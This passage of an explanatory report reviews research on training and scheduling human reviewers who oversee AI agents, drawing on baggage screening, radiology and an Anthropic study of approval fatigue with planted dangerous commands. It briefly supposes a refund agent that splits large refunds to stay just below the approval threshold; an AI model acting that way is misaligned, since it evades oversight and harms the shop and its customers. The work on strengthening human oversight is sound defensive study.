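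The preparation did change how people played. Both prepared groups were quicker to give the AI the dangerous work, which its sturdier aircraft could survive. Eight of the 20 readers said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. People who had practised were more willing to let the AI run on its own, which has both benefits and drawbacks when their job is to catch its mistakes. Players found it useful to know how the AI made decisions and what it was good and bad at, but most had no use for its formulas. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a guide with guided practice and free experiment. They did not measure whether anyone caught the AI's errors, so their recommendation is only a plausible suggestion for training reviewers.

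*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how to display an agent's work. Participants who saw a long list of the agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. A course should therefore test whether trainees find the errors, because they can become faster and more confident without becoming more accurate.

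People may also misunderstand what overseeing an AI involves. In the workshops of *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants were supposed to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing the marks. Later they proposed focusing on cases where a mistake was likely or would do the most harm, such as full marks, zero marks and narrow fails. A new refund reviewer might similarly work out every case from scratch, which takes longer than the job allows.

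### Whether help from AI lasts

AI can also help during training by pointing out what trainees should notice, but they may then rely on it and learn less. He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tool and tutor?* with 576 medical trainees who were new to reading lung scans. All of them heard a one-hour lecture and watched a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, then judged whether the growths in a series of 30 scans were cancerous. The AI outlined the growth and estimated how likely it was to be cancer, and it was right about 25 of the 30 scans.

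In the first experiment, each of the 336 trainees had AI help only in the workshop, only while judging the scans, in both, or in neither. Half of the scans showed cancer, so the false alarm rates in the table follow from the published accuracy and catch rates. The d′ values are calculated from the group averages.

| Help from AI | Correct judgments | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
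| None | 68% | 79% | 43% | 1.0 |
| In the workshop only | 71% | 75% | 33% | 1.1 |
| While judging only | 76% | 71% | 20% | 1.4 |
| Both | 81% | 83% | 21% | 1.8 |

Trainees who had seen the AI only in the workshop judged more scans correctly on their own than those who had never seen it. They improved by raising fewer false alarms. They also caught slightly fewer cancers, although that drop could be due to chance. They had mainly become stricter about calling a growth cancerous. Such training might do harm if a reviewer's main task is to catch faults, even though overall accuracy rose.

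The second experiment, with 240 other trainees, was more encouraging. One group had the AI's help with the first 15 scans but not the last 15. On the last 15, they were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for trainees who had worked alone throughout, and their catch rate was ten percentage points higher. While they had the AI's help, they rejected 76% of its wrong answers and only 14% of its right ones, so they weren't simply copying it.

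The comparison group received no feedback on the first 15 scans, so the benefit may have come from getting any useful second opinion. A teacher who gave the correct diagnosis after each scan might have achieved as much or more. The test also followed immediately, so the experiment shows that the skill remained once the AI was removed, but not whether it would last for months.

Other experiments that He and colleagues describe had the opposite result. School students who got complete solutions to mathematics problems from a chatbot did worse once they lost access to it. Programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar set of tools were later worse at reading and correcting code, especially if they had let the AI write it. He and colleagues suggest that the scans explain the difference, because trainees could always see the evidence beside the AI's answer and still had to judge it. The trainees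 also competed for a cash prize, which gave them a reason to think.

If this explanation is right, an AI assistant for reviewers should mark the relevant lines in the log and leave the whole log visible. An assistant that replaces the log with a verdict such as "refund correct" would be more like the chatbot that solved the students' problems. Either way, the employer should test trainees without the assistant before concluding that they have learned.

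### How long training lasts

The evidence on forgetting comes mostly from security courses. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people's quiz scores returned to their original level within four to five months, and one in which the benefit of a single session disappeared after a month. At UC San Diego Health, how often people clicked phishing links had no clear relation to how recently they had taken the compulsory annual course. Those who had finished it within the past 30 days did about as well as those who had not taken it for over a year. The course seems to have had little effect to begin with, so repeating it more often would not have helped.

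Experience on the job does not replace practice. In Koller and colleagues' data, screeners who had worked longer were no better at detecting prohibited items once the researchers controlled for age. At the two airports that tested the adaptive program, screeners who used the weaker conventional program did not improve in six months, although they were presumably searching bags for much of that time. People learn little from work if they don't find out what they missed, and a reviewer who wrongly approves a refund usually isn't corrected either.

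None of these studies stopped the screeners' practice and measured how quickly their skill faded, so the best interval for refreshers is unknown. Short weekly sessions have the best record, though no study compared them with longer monthly sessions. An employer could start with weekly practice and make it less frequent for reviewers whose results stay high. Reviewers should most often practise spotting the faults they rarely see at work, because their ordinary work doesn't keep that knowledge fresh.

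### A lesson for the refund agent

The following lesson is inferred from this evidence, and nobody has tested it. It is for new reviewers who check the refund agent's logs after the agent has finished. They first spend half an hour learning the shop's refund rules, the parts of a log and the agent's most common errors. Then they practise on cases that become harder in five stages. Each faulty case has a similar-looking correct one, so that reviewers don't learn to reject everything unusual.

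| Stage | Example of a fault | Similar case that is sound |
|---|---|---|
| One line breaks a rule | Refund for a damaged lamp delivered 41 days ago, when the limit is 30 | The same refund 29 days after delivery |
| Two neighbouring lines disagree | The order lists one toaster at €30, and the agent refunds €60 | The order lists two broken toasters at €30 each |
| Two distant lines disagree | The customer complains about the white kettle, and the agent refunds the steel one | The customer first names the white kettle, then corrects this to the steel one |
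| A step is missing | The agent pays without checking for an earlier refund | The check appears in an unusual place |
| Permitted steps form a suspicious sequence | New e-mail address, password link, refund to a card added an hour ago | New e-mail address confirmed from the old one, refund to the original card |

The lesson leaves out faults that trigger an error message because those are easy to notice, just as screeners already recognised guns. Within each stage, the logs grow longer and the agent's summaries sound more reassuring (e.g. "refunded damaged kettle"), which makes faults harder to spot, as covering a weapon with other objects does. Trainees move on when they have judged, say, eight of the last ten cases correctly and marked the right lines. That threshold is arbitrary, and the employer should adjust it after seeing how trainees do. Someone who spots wrong amounts but overlooks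 missing steps gets more cases with missing steps.

For each case, the trainee approves or rejects the refund, marks the lines that decided it, and rates their confidence. They can open the order record before deciding. In some cases the log alone is not enough, and the trainee has to recognise this. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that people need help recognising when the evidence they have can't support their conclusion.

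The program gives the answer immediately after each decision, whether it was correct or not. If a trainee approves the refund for the wrong kettle, the program shows lines 1, 3 and 5 side by side with the message, "The customer complained about the white kettle, but the refund matches the price of the steel one. Compare the item in the complaint with the item in the refund before you approve." The second sentence matters because pointing out clues alone did not help in the phishing campaigns. The trainee then chooses what to do about the fault, such as reversing the payment or passing the case to a supervisor. A few cases later, the same kind of fault appears again with a different product, price and customer.

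After a false alarm, the program explains why the case was sound. Without this feedback, trainees could raise their catch rate just by flagging more cases. The lesson doesn't need an AI to suggest answers, since experts have already determined the right ones. If reviewers will have an AI assistant at work, a later session can introduce one whose suggestions are sometimes wrong, and end with cases that trainees judge alone.

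Twenty cases in each of the five stages take three hours and 20 minutes at two minutes a log, which fits into a trainee's first week. After that, 20 minutes a week covers about ten cases. Trainees should do the sessions in paid time with no queue waiting, because a page that pops up during work is easy to close. If a reviewer misses a fault at work, the explanation can wait until the next day, since that delay did no harm in the phishing trial.

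To test whether the lesson works, the employer can give it to a randomly chosen half of the new reviewers at once and to the rest three months later. During those three months, it compares what share of known faults each group catches in its ordinary work and how often each group raises false alarms. Some of the faults should be kinds the lesson doesn't cover, such as a refund in the wrong currency. If the trained group does better only on the kinds it has practised, adding new kinds of fault to the lesson will probably help more than adding hours.

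## Why rare faults are missed, and what planted faults do about it

Reviewers see plenty of faults in practice sessions, but in ordinary work perhaps one action in 1,000 contains one. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they know exactly what to look for. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. An employer can reduce it by planting known faults in the review queue, but this mainly helps reviewers find faults that resemble the planted ones.

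### Stopping early and wanting more evidence

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in noisy images that imitated baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota recount in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Targets in real searches can be even rarer. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

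Wolfe and Van Wert later explained the effect with two thresholds. The quitting threshold determines how long a person searches before deciding there is nothing to find. The identification threshold, which corresponds to the criterion, c, determines how much evidence the person wants before calling something a target. When targets are rare, people stop sooner and want more evidence.

In the kettle case, a reviewer who stops checking early never looks at the order, and one who wants more evidence before flagging a fault sees both prices but approves the refund.

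Some misses have a simpler cause: people answer too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people who got used to answering "no target" often pressed that button too soon, even though they had seen the target. Many of these misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe later found that people still often missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct themselves. Still, a short delay before each payment and an "undo" button would be little trouble for the shop.

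The quitting threshold also can't explain every miss. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* concludes that early stopping does not cause the misses when the display moves. A reviewer monitoring an agent live is in a similar position, because the log keeps moving whether or not they are paying attention.

### What the combined experiments show

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people searched when about half the displays contained a target with how they searched when at most 30% did. When targets were rare, people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they wanted before reporting a target, was 1.80 standard deviations higher (g = −1.80, 95% interval −2.14 to −1.46; negative because the researchers subtracted the rare condition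 from the common one). If criteria follow a bell curve, the average person searching for rare targets wants more evidence than about 96% of people searching for common ones.

Sensitivity, d′, did not reliably change (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Rarity therefore seems to make a reviewer like Ana, who catches 90% of faults, perform like Ben, who has the same d′ but catches 70%. But Buser and colleagues found that d′ rises misleadingly when baggage screeners become stricter. If the same happened in these experiments, skill could have fallen slightly even though d′ did not reliably change.

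Radiologists and security officers showed no detectable difference from novices, so an employer shouldn't expect experience to protect reviewers from the effect. The kind of image and the time limit made no detectable difference either. The shift grew with the gap between the common and rare conditions.

The true average may be smaller than 1.80. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish striking results and leave others unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a more likely cause. They also calculate that 95% of future experiments should find a shift between 0.10 and 3.50 standard deviations, always towards a stricter criterion. This is good evidence that the effect exists, but a shift of 0.10 would hardly matter in practice. The researchers also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140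 comparisons that qualified, and few of these involved targets rarer than 1%. Estimates of how strict people become when one action in 1,000 contains a fault therefore rely largely on extrapolation.

Feedback made the effect worse. The shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right than when they got no feedback, although the interval was wide (0.08 to 1.86). Caruso and colleagues attribute this to people learning from nearly every message that there was nothing to find, and so coming to expect nothing. Without feedback, someone who has answered "no target" hundreds of times may start to wonder what they are missing. They cite experiments on road hazards and on matching unfamiliar faces in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback.

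Reviewers of agents rarely learn whether they were right, so the effect on them may be weaker than in many laboratory experiments. But months of approvals without a complaint may influence them in the same way as a long series of "correct" messages.

### Delays and displays

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried to keep people from ending their searches too early by giving "speeding tickets" to those who answered too fast. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that people then took longer but were no more accurate. They may have decided as quickly as before and then waited. An "approve" button that stays grey for 30 seconds would encourage reviewers to do the same.

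Peltier and Becker tried to make people search more thoroughly by showing them where they had already looked. In three experiments, students searched crowded "Where's Waldo?" pictures, one in ten of which contained Waldo. In the first, each part of the picture stayed dim until the student looked at it. Students found Waldo in 76% of the pictures that contained him with this display and 65% without it, and their false alarm rate was slightly lower with it. In the second, each part dimmed after the student had looked at it, and the catch rate was 53% with the display and 66% without it. In the third, the computer uncovered the parts one by one in reading order. The catch rate was 59% with this display and 71% without it, and the false alarm rate was 27% with it and 22% without it. A fourth experiment, which used letters, tested both eye-controlled displays and found no clear effect of either.

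In the second experiment, students whose display dimmed the parts they had seen were less than half as likely to look at a part again (13% versus 30%). A log display that greys out the lines a reviewer has read might likewise discourage them from going back to line 1 of the kettle log, which they have to do to see that line 5 is wrong.

One change of instructions did remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people pointed to the item most like the target, whether or not the target was there. This would be useless at an airport because it produces a suspect item in every display. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the suspect item was a target, the effect came back.

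### Rewards, warnings and appeals

People can become more alert to rare targets if finding them earns a larger reward. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, had people look for three targets, which appeared in 70%, 20% and 10% of the displays that contained a target. In one experiment, finding the most common target earned 1 point, the middle one 2 and the rarest 7. In another, with different participants, every target earned 2 points. Points gave participants entries to a £25 lottery.

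People found the rare target faster and missed it less often when it earned 7 points, but they still missed it more often than the common one. If they had cared only about expected reward, the two targets should have mattered equally, since 70% × 1 and 10% × 7 are both 0.7. The comparison between the experiments was exploratory, and its result was clearer for speed than for misses. Earlier studies of reward had mixed results, but reward worked well in one where people lost more points for a miss than for a false alarm.

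Kunar and colleagues tested cheaper ways to motivate people, with 20 participants in each condition. Most experiments used 500 mammograms, 4% of which showed a cancer that people without medical training could recognise after a short lesson. The table compares each condition with a group that received no motivational message or pledge, except in the last row, where the comparison group received a neutral text.

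| What participants read or did | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False report that they were missing about 40% of cancers, when most people missed 20% | Fewer | More |
| False report that they were doing better than most | No clear change | No clear change |
| False report that they were making too many misses and too many false alarms | No clear change | More |
| Signed a pledge to do their best, then searched for letters | Fewer | No clear change |
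| Signed the same pledge, then searched mammograms | No clear change | No clear change |
| Read about the harm that wrong diagnoses do, then searched mammograms | Fewer | No clear change |

The false report about misses loosened people's criterion without improving their sensitivity. An employer couldn't keep up such a lie for long, and reviewers who discovered it would have reason to distrust genuine feedback. Explaining why the work matters is honest and takes almost no effort. The shop could show new reviewers what happened to a customer whose account a thief emptied. But Kunar and colleagues' participants read their text just before a single session, and nobody knows whether such an explanation would still work after a month of ordinary shifts.

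Only one of the seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007 helped people catch more rare targets. They interrupted the search with short bursts in which half of the images contained a target and people received feedback after each image. Peltier and Becker point out that this also led people to raise more false alarms.

### Four experiments with planted targets

Becker and colleagues tested whether targets scattered through the work would help as much as a burst. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. Each student searched 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T, and received no feedback. In another block, they searched 250 more, with 50 extra displays added. For half of the students, the extra displays came as a burst in the middle, and half of them contained a T. For the others, all 50 contained a T and came at random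 moments. After each extra display, the computer circled the T in red, if there was one, and left the picture on the screen for three seconds.

Only the ordinary displays counted towards the results. Students caught more Ts in the block with extra displays, and the two versions worked about equally well. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition and did not noticeably change. Students also took longer to decide that a display contained no T (2.99 seconds instead of 2.76).

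The second experiment tested whether planting one kind of target helps people find another. This time 160 students looked for both a T and an O. Each appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays, and the researchers varied how often each appeared in the 50 planted ones. The more often they planted a letter, the more its catch rate improved. When they planted only one of the letters, students got no better at finding the other. However, the unplanted letter's share of all displays had also fallen, from 10% to 7.5%.

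In the third experiment, the researchers tracked the eyes of 32 students while planting one letter in 80% of the extra displays and the other in 20%. The overall catch rate rose from 68% to 76%. Planting mainly changed where students looked. They looked first at items that resembled the letter they had seen most often in planted displays, and the share of target displays in which they never looked at the target fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. They did not look at more items before giving up (about 17 of 24 in both blocks), and they were no more likely to recognise a target when they looked straight at it.

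The fourth experiment withheld feedback from some of its 81 students. The catch rate for the frequently planted letter rose from 71% to 79%, and the gain did not differ significantly between students who got feedback and those who didn't. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because people can't count a planted target they missed and never heard about, and students without feedback missed about 30% of the targets.

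The evidence that feedback adds value is weak. Students who received it had higher catch rates overall, but this difference covered both blocks, including the one without feedback, so the groups may have differed from the start. Feedback also seemed to help students find the letter that the researchers rarely planted, but that result was significant only on a one-sided test.

### When feedback helps and when it harms

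Caruso and colleagues found that feedback makes people stricter, while Becker and colleagues recommend it. The finding and the recommendation can be reconciled by looking at which cases the feedback covers. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 cases, one of which contains a natural fault. Feedback on every case would produce 999 messages that the case was sound and one that it wasn't, so the reviewer would learn that faults hardly ever occur. If the employer instead plants 20 faults and gives feedback only on those, all 20 messages report a fault, and the reviewer learns that faults occur regularly.

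By the same reasoning, feedback on some planted cases that contain no fault should do little harm. In the burst version of Becker and colleagues' first experiment, half of the messages were reports that there was no target, and students in that version improved about as much as the other students.

It is less certain that planting faults would leave the false alarm rate unchanged. Becker and colleagues' letters were so easy to tell apart that students raised too few false alarms to calculate d′ or the criterion. In the 2007 experiment, the images were harder to judge and false alarms rose. Action logs are full of odd but legitimate steps, so they are probably more like the harder images. If planting raised the false alarm rate by one percentage point, overseers would raise almost 1,000 extra flags for every 100,000 actions an agent takes. An expert who spent five minutes on each flag would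 need about 83 hours to check them.

### Threat image projection at airports

Many airports already plant targets while screeners work, using a method called threat image projection. The software merges a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports the planted item learns immediately that it was fictional. The software also records every catch and miss. Many airports that follow EU rules require screeners below a minimum catch rate to retrain and pass an image test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 2022).

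It is hard to establish whether this helps screeners catch real weapons. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that hadn't, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But the United States keeps its performance data secret, so outside researchers can't easily find out which images work best or how often they should appear.

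A third of planted images look unrealistic, and most of these show loose items in a tray, such as shoes and wallets. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from the screeners' own airport. Of the images with loose items, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of those with bags. Some weapons appeared to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. Others were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

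To avoid such flaws, the researchers suggest combining the weapon and bag images in advance and checking each result. At a checkpoint, this works only if the screener can't see the real bag. People who review AI agents usually see only records on a screen, so their employer can plant whole cases that experts have checked.

### Planting faults in an agent's queue

An airport's planted bomb is only an image, but an agent's planted action could have real consequences. Suppose the shop plants a request to refund €85 for the wrong kettle, and the reviewer approves it. The shop must ensure that no money is actually sent. Running planted cases in a separate copy of the shop's systems, with invented customers and a payment service that can't reach a bank, would be safer than relying on a hidden "test" label, which another program might ignore. Approving the refund would then change only the copy.

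The safeguard has to cover everything else a reviewer can do, such as reversing a payment, freezing an account or writing to the customer. If the reviewer escalates the case, the expert who receives it should see at once that it is planted. The shop also needs to keep planted cases out of its accounts and any data it uses to improve the agent.

Reviewers must not be able to recognise planted cases. It is probably best to base these cases on real faults that experts have found, with the names, products and prices changed. The copied systems should respond as slowly as the real ones. Some planted cases should contain no fault, because otherwise a reviewer who recognises an invented customer will know that something is wrong. The employer can check whether planted cases are recognisable much as Riz à Porta and colleagues did, by asking a few reviewers to guess which of last week's cases were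 planted. If they guess better than chance, they can explain how they recognised them.

The planted faults also have to vary. If the shop plants only wrong amounts, the second letter experiment suggests that reviewers will get no better at noticing missing steps or suspicious sequences, so each serious kind of fault needs to appear regularly in the queue. Becker and colleagues think that a varied set of weapons might make people more alert to weapons in general, but nobody has shown this, and it is even less clear what would count as similar faults in a log. The shop also needs to update its collection whenever a new version of the agent starts to make different mistakes.

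The hardest question may be how many faults to plant. In the letter experiments, planted displays made up a sixth to a quarter of the total. For a reviewer who handles 200 real cases a day at two minutes each, a sixth would mean 40 planted cases and 80 extra minutes. Planting 2% would mean four cases and eight minutes, which is enough to measure reviewers over a couple of months but may be too little to change what they expect. In Caruso and colleagues' data, each percentage point of difference in prevalence was associated with a change of about 0.05 standard deviations in the criterion, so raising the share of faults from 0.1% to 2% would loosen the criterion by only 0.1 standard deviations. This estimate is rough at best, because the data come from prevalence differences of 25 points or more.

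A burst may be an easier way to reach a high share of faults for a short time. The shop could schedule the weekly practice session just before a reviewer's most important work, such as large refunds. But the students in Becker and colleagues' experiment met the burst partway through the task itself, and reviewers who know they are practising may not expect more faults afterwards. Telling reviewers that faults are common is not a reliable substitute either. Hadjipanayi and colleagues describe studies in which this made little difference because people relied on what they had experienced.

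### Faults that nobody has thought of

An employer can plant only faults that someone has already found or imagined. Suppose that, after an update, the refund agent begins to split large refunds into several small ones, each just below the amount that needs approval. If the shop has never planted such a case, its reviewers have had no help noticing it. They may be more likely to miss it if they have learned from the planted cases to check products and prices first. A reviewer can catch 95% of the planted faults and none of the split refunds, so the shop could not detect the problem from its reviewers' scores.

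Someone therefore has to look for new kinds of fault without a list. The shop could ask reviewers to report any step they can't explain, even if it breaks no rule they know. It could also have experts read a random sample of approved cases in full. If one case in 1,000 contains the new fault, an expert has to read about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At two minutes each, that takes 100 hours. Meanwhile, an agent that handles 10,000 cases a day would keep making the mistake about ten times a day.

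## Shift length, workload and rotation

Reviewers who expect faults may still catch fewer of them as a session goes on. European Union aviation law addresses this by requiring screeners to stop inspecting X-ray images after 20 minutes. Tests of that limit suggest that, at least within the first hour, the number of items a person handles per minute matters more than how long they have been inspecting.

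### The clock test and its explanations

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which Royal Air Force radar operators watched a hand move round a clock-like dial and reported its occasional jumps. According to *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015), the operators missed more and more jumps during the first half-hour, and then their performance levelled off. Short breaks restored their performance, but operators who also had to listen for a telephone call did worse.

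Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Many later experiments reproduced it, and some found that about half of the drop came in the first 15 minutes. They still disagree about the cause. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, describe three explanations:

- Spent resources: attention draws on a limited supply, which runs down with use.
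- Boredom: the task is so monotonous that the mind wanders.
- Saving effort: people protect their energy, without necessarily deciding to, by working faster and reporting fewer targets.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If boredom is the cause, people should do worst when little is happening. If they have used up their attention, they should do worst when they are busy, and also slow down. If they are saving effort, they should speed up, miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. An employer who knew which explanation was right would know whether to give reviewers more rest, more variety or fewer cases.

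### Waiting for a signal and searching at one's own pace

Mackworth's operators had a different job from most reviewers. Each jump of the clock hand was over in a moment, and an operator who looked away missed it for good. In the 42 vigilance experiments combined in a 1995 analysis, no signal lasted longer than a second and a half. A screener, by contrast, can stop the belt and look at a bag again. Speed and colleagues compare these two kinds of task, and overseeing agents involves both.

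| | Waiting for a signal | Searching at one's own pace |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pace | The display | The person searching |
| How long the target stays visible | Often less than a second | Until the person decides |
| After a lapse of attention | The target has gone | The person can look again |
| Closest form of agent oversight | Watching log entries as they appear | Checking a finished log |

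When people wait for brief signals, their performance often drops within 10 to 15 minutes. In inspection work, the drop sometimes comes that early, sometimes later and sometimes not at all, according to Speed and colleagues. Some researchers have argued that the drop occurs only in tasks that involve no searching.

Approval requests fall between the two. A request stays on the screen until someone answers it, so the reviewer can take as long as necessary. But the agent waits for the answer, and a growing queue or an impatient customer can rush the reviewer almost as much as a moving dial.

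### Testing the 20-minute rule

After 20 minutes at the X-ray screen, a European screener must take a ten-minute break or move to another post, such as searching bags by hand. Citing an airport security expert, Buser thinks the limit probably came from vigilance experiments rather than research on baggage screening. US screeners work in 30-minute sessions with about an hour between them, and the origin of that limit is also unclear.

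The hour-long laboratory experiment by Buser and colleagues tested the European rule. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked straight through. Neither group got worse at detecting threats over the hour, and the breaks made no difference to detection. However, the screeners who had no breaks reported more distress.

An hour of screening in a laboratory is a mild test, because the screeners knew that researchers were watching and at least one bag in eight contained a threat. The 2023 study therefore moved to an international airport, where for 18 weeks one group of screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time and a control group for about 20. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, but analysed only those who completed at least eight sessions, which left 22 in the long-session group and 19 controls. Together they inspected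 436,512 images in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. The catch rates come from the airport's planted images.

Screeners in the long-session group caught 85.5% of the planted threats, and the controls caught 85.7%. Within the long sessions, the catch rate fell over time only when the load was high, meaning that the screener had inspected many images per minute since the session began. The following catch rates are calculated from Buser and colleagues' statistical model for a typical screener around midday. "Early" and "late" mean one standard deviation before and after the average point in a session, and "low" and "high" load mean one standard deviation below and above the average load.

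| Load | Early in the session | Late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| High | 87% | 81% |

The decline at average load could be due to chance. At high load, the screener's miss rate rises from 13% to 19%, an increase large enough to matter.

These results fit the effort-saving explanation best. If boredom were the cause, the catch rate should have fallen most in quiet sessions, but it held steady there. Depleted mental resources would explain the drop under high load, but not why screeners got faster over time and sent fewer bags for a manual search. But the researchers couldn't tell which rejected bags were harmless, so they don't know whether screeners came to need more evidence before rejecting a bag or became less skilful.

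The study probably understates the effects of requiring screeners to work a full hour. Screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and they ended 129 of the 1,170 long sessions for their own reasons. The average session lasted 35 minutes, so the late-session figures come disproportionately from people who felt able to continue. Fifteen screeners answered a survey. On average, they said the work became difficult after 39 minutes and the ideal session length was 32 minutes. The long-session group reported no more distress than the controls, perhaps because they could decide when to stop.

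Buser and colleagues suggest allowing 30 to 40 minutes if other airports get the same results. They found that differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in catch rates as time, load, time of day and the date combined. Choosing and training reviewers well is therefore likely to raise catch rates more than fine-tuning their breaks.

### Where the clock does matter

Data from another airport also support a time limit. Meuter and Lacherez (2016), whose results Buser and colleagues summarise, examined how often screeners caught planted threat images in sessions of up to 30 minutes. At a low pace, screeners caught as many threats at the end as at the beginning. When they inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. Because most of the decline came after 20 minutes, a 20-minute limit looks sensible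 for a busy checkpoint, even if it is unnecessary for a quiet one.

In both airport studies, researchers measured load by how many images a screener got through, which depends on the screener as well as the queue of passengers. Screeners who choose to hurry will have a high load and may miss more because they are hurrying. Busy periods may also bring different passengers with different bags. So neither study shows what would happen if an employer deliberately gave people fewer items.

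The exact timing of breaks seems to matter little. Buser and colleagues describe an experiment in which novices did a simulated baggage task for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, another took a five-minute break after every 20, and a third took breaks whenever they wanted. The three groups performed equally well. This suggests that an employer can let novices choose when to rest, but it doesn't show that they can do without breaks, since all three groups could take them.

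Much longer sessions do lead to more misses. In *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, Ghylin, Drury and colleagues had 66 airport screeners inspect simulated bags without breaks for four hours or until they had seen 1,000 images. The screeners caught fewer threats in the third and fourth hours than in the first, and raised fewer false alarms from the second hour onwards. Their sensitivity did not change on a measure similar to d′, so they seem to have become stricter about what they reported. The security agency that supplied the data wanted the true rates kept secret, so outsiders can't tell how large the decline was.

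Ghylin and colleagues also separated the time screeners spent searching from the time they took to recognise a threat and respond. After an hour or more, screeners who found a real threat had spent less time searching than in the first hour, but took just as long to recognise it. Similarly, a reviewer in the fifth hour of reading logs might still recognise a refund for the wrong kettle, but be less likely to scroll back to the customer's message and compare.

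Older inspection studies summarised by Ghylin and colleagues had mixed results. Aircraft inspectors who worked at their own pace for four hours, and rested when they chose, did as well in the second half as in the first. In a different aircraft inspection task, a three-minute break every 20 minutes improved performance, but only when the task lasted two hours and was done by day. People who searched for weeds from a moving helicopter could not set their own pace, and their detection rate fell by almost half between the morning and the afternoon.

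A much larger test comes from breast screening in England, where two readers examine each mammogram, typically in batches of about 35 women. If both readers go through a batch in the same order, the last women may get two tired readings. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested a remedy in a trial published in 2016, with about 1.2 million women at 46 screening centres. For half of the batches, the second reader went through the images in the opposite order to the first. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with this arrangement and 0.87% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Either the readers did not tire much within a batch, or the effect was too small for the new order to help. The trial didn't test breaks or longer sessions.

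### Limiting the pace

The shop should consider how fast the refund agent's reviewers have to work before it considers how long their shifts are. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each log gets through 200 cases in six hours and 40 minutes. If a sale doubles the number of refunds and a manager asks everyone to clear 400 cases in the same time, each log gets one minute, but a 500-word log takes just over two minutes to read. Reviewers then have to skip about half of the text, and no schedule of breaks can fix that. The shop would do better to let the queue grow, or to decide openly which cases will go unread.

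A cap on the queue won't slow down people who hurry by choice, and forced delays did not make people more accurate in the search experiments. The shop can test whether smaller queues help by giving them to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and comparing what share of planted faults each group catches.

The shop can use the same planted faults to find out when sessions become too long. With 40 reviewers and four planted faults a day for each, it collects 160 results a day. It needs about 200 results from the start of sessions and 200 from the end to have a good chance of noticing a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of faults caught, so a week is enough if the faults are varied. Until then, sessions of 30 to 40 minutes with the freedom to stop earlier are a reasonable guess, though that guess is based on baggage screeners.

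Rotation should also change what the person does. A screener who leaves the X-ray screen goes to talk to passengers or search bags by hand, but a reviewer who moves from refund logs to address-change logs is still reading logs. Answering customers directly would be a bigger change and keep the reviewer familiar with the shop's rules. None of these studies compared different activities between sessions, so this is only a plausible suggestion. Content moderators rotate partly to limit their exposure to disturbing material.

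### Approval fatigue

Users of coding agents can face dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and defines approval fatigue as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. The users and the agent both changed in between, so the increase doesn't show that people have become more careless.

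A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work, which shows they are willing to say no. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

An experiment with planted faults provides much better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who saw it after 50 or more other requests.

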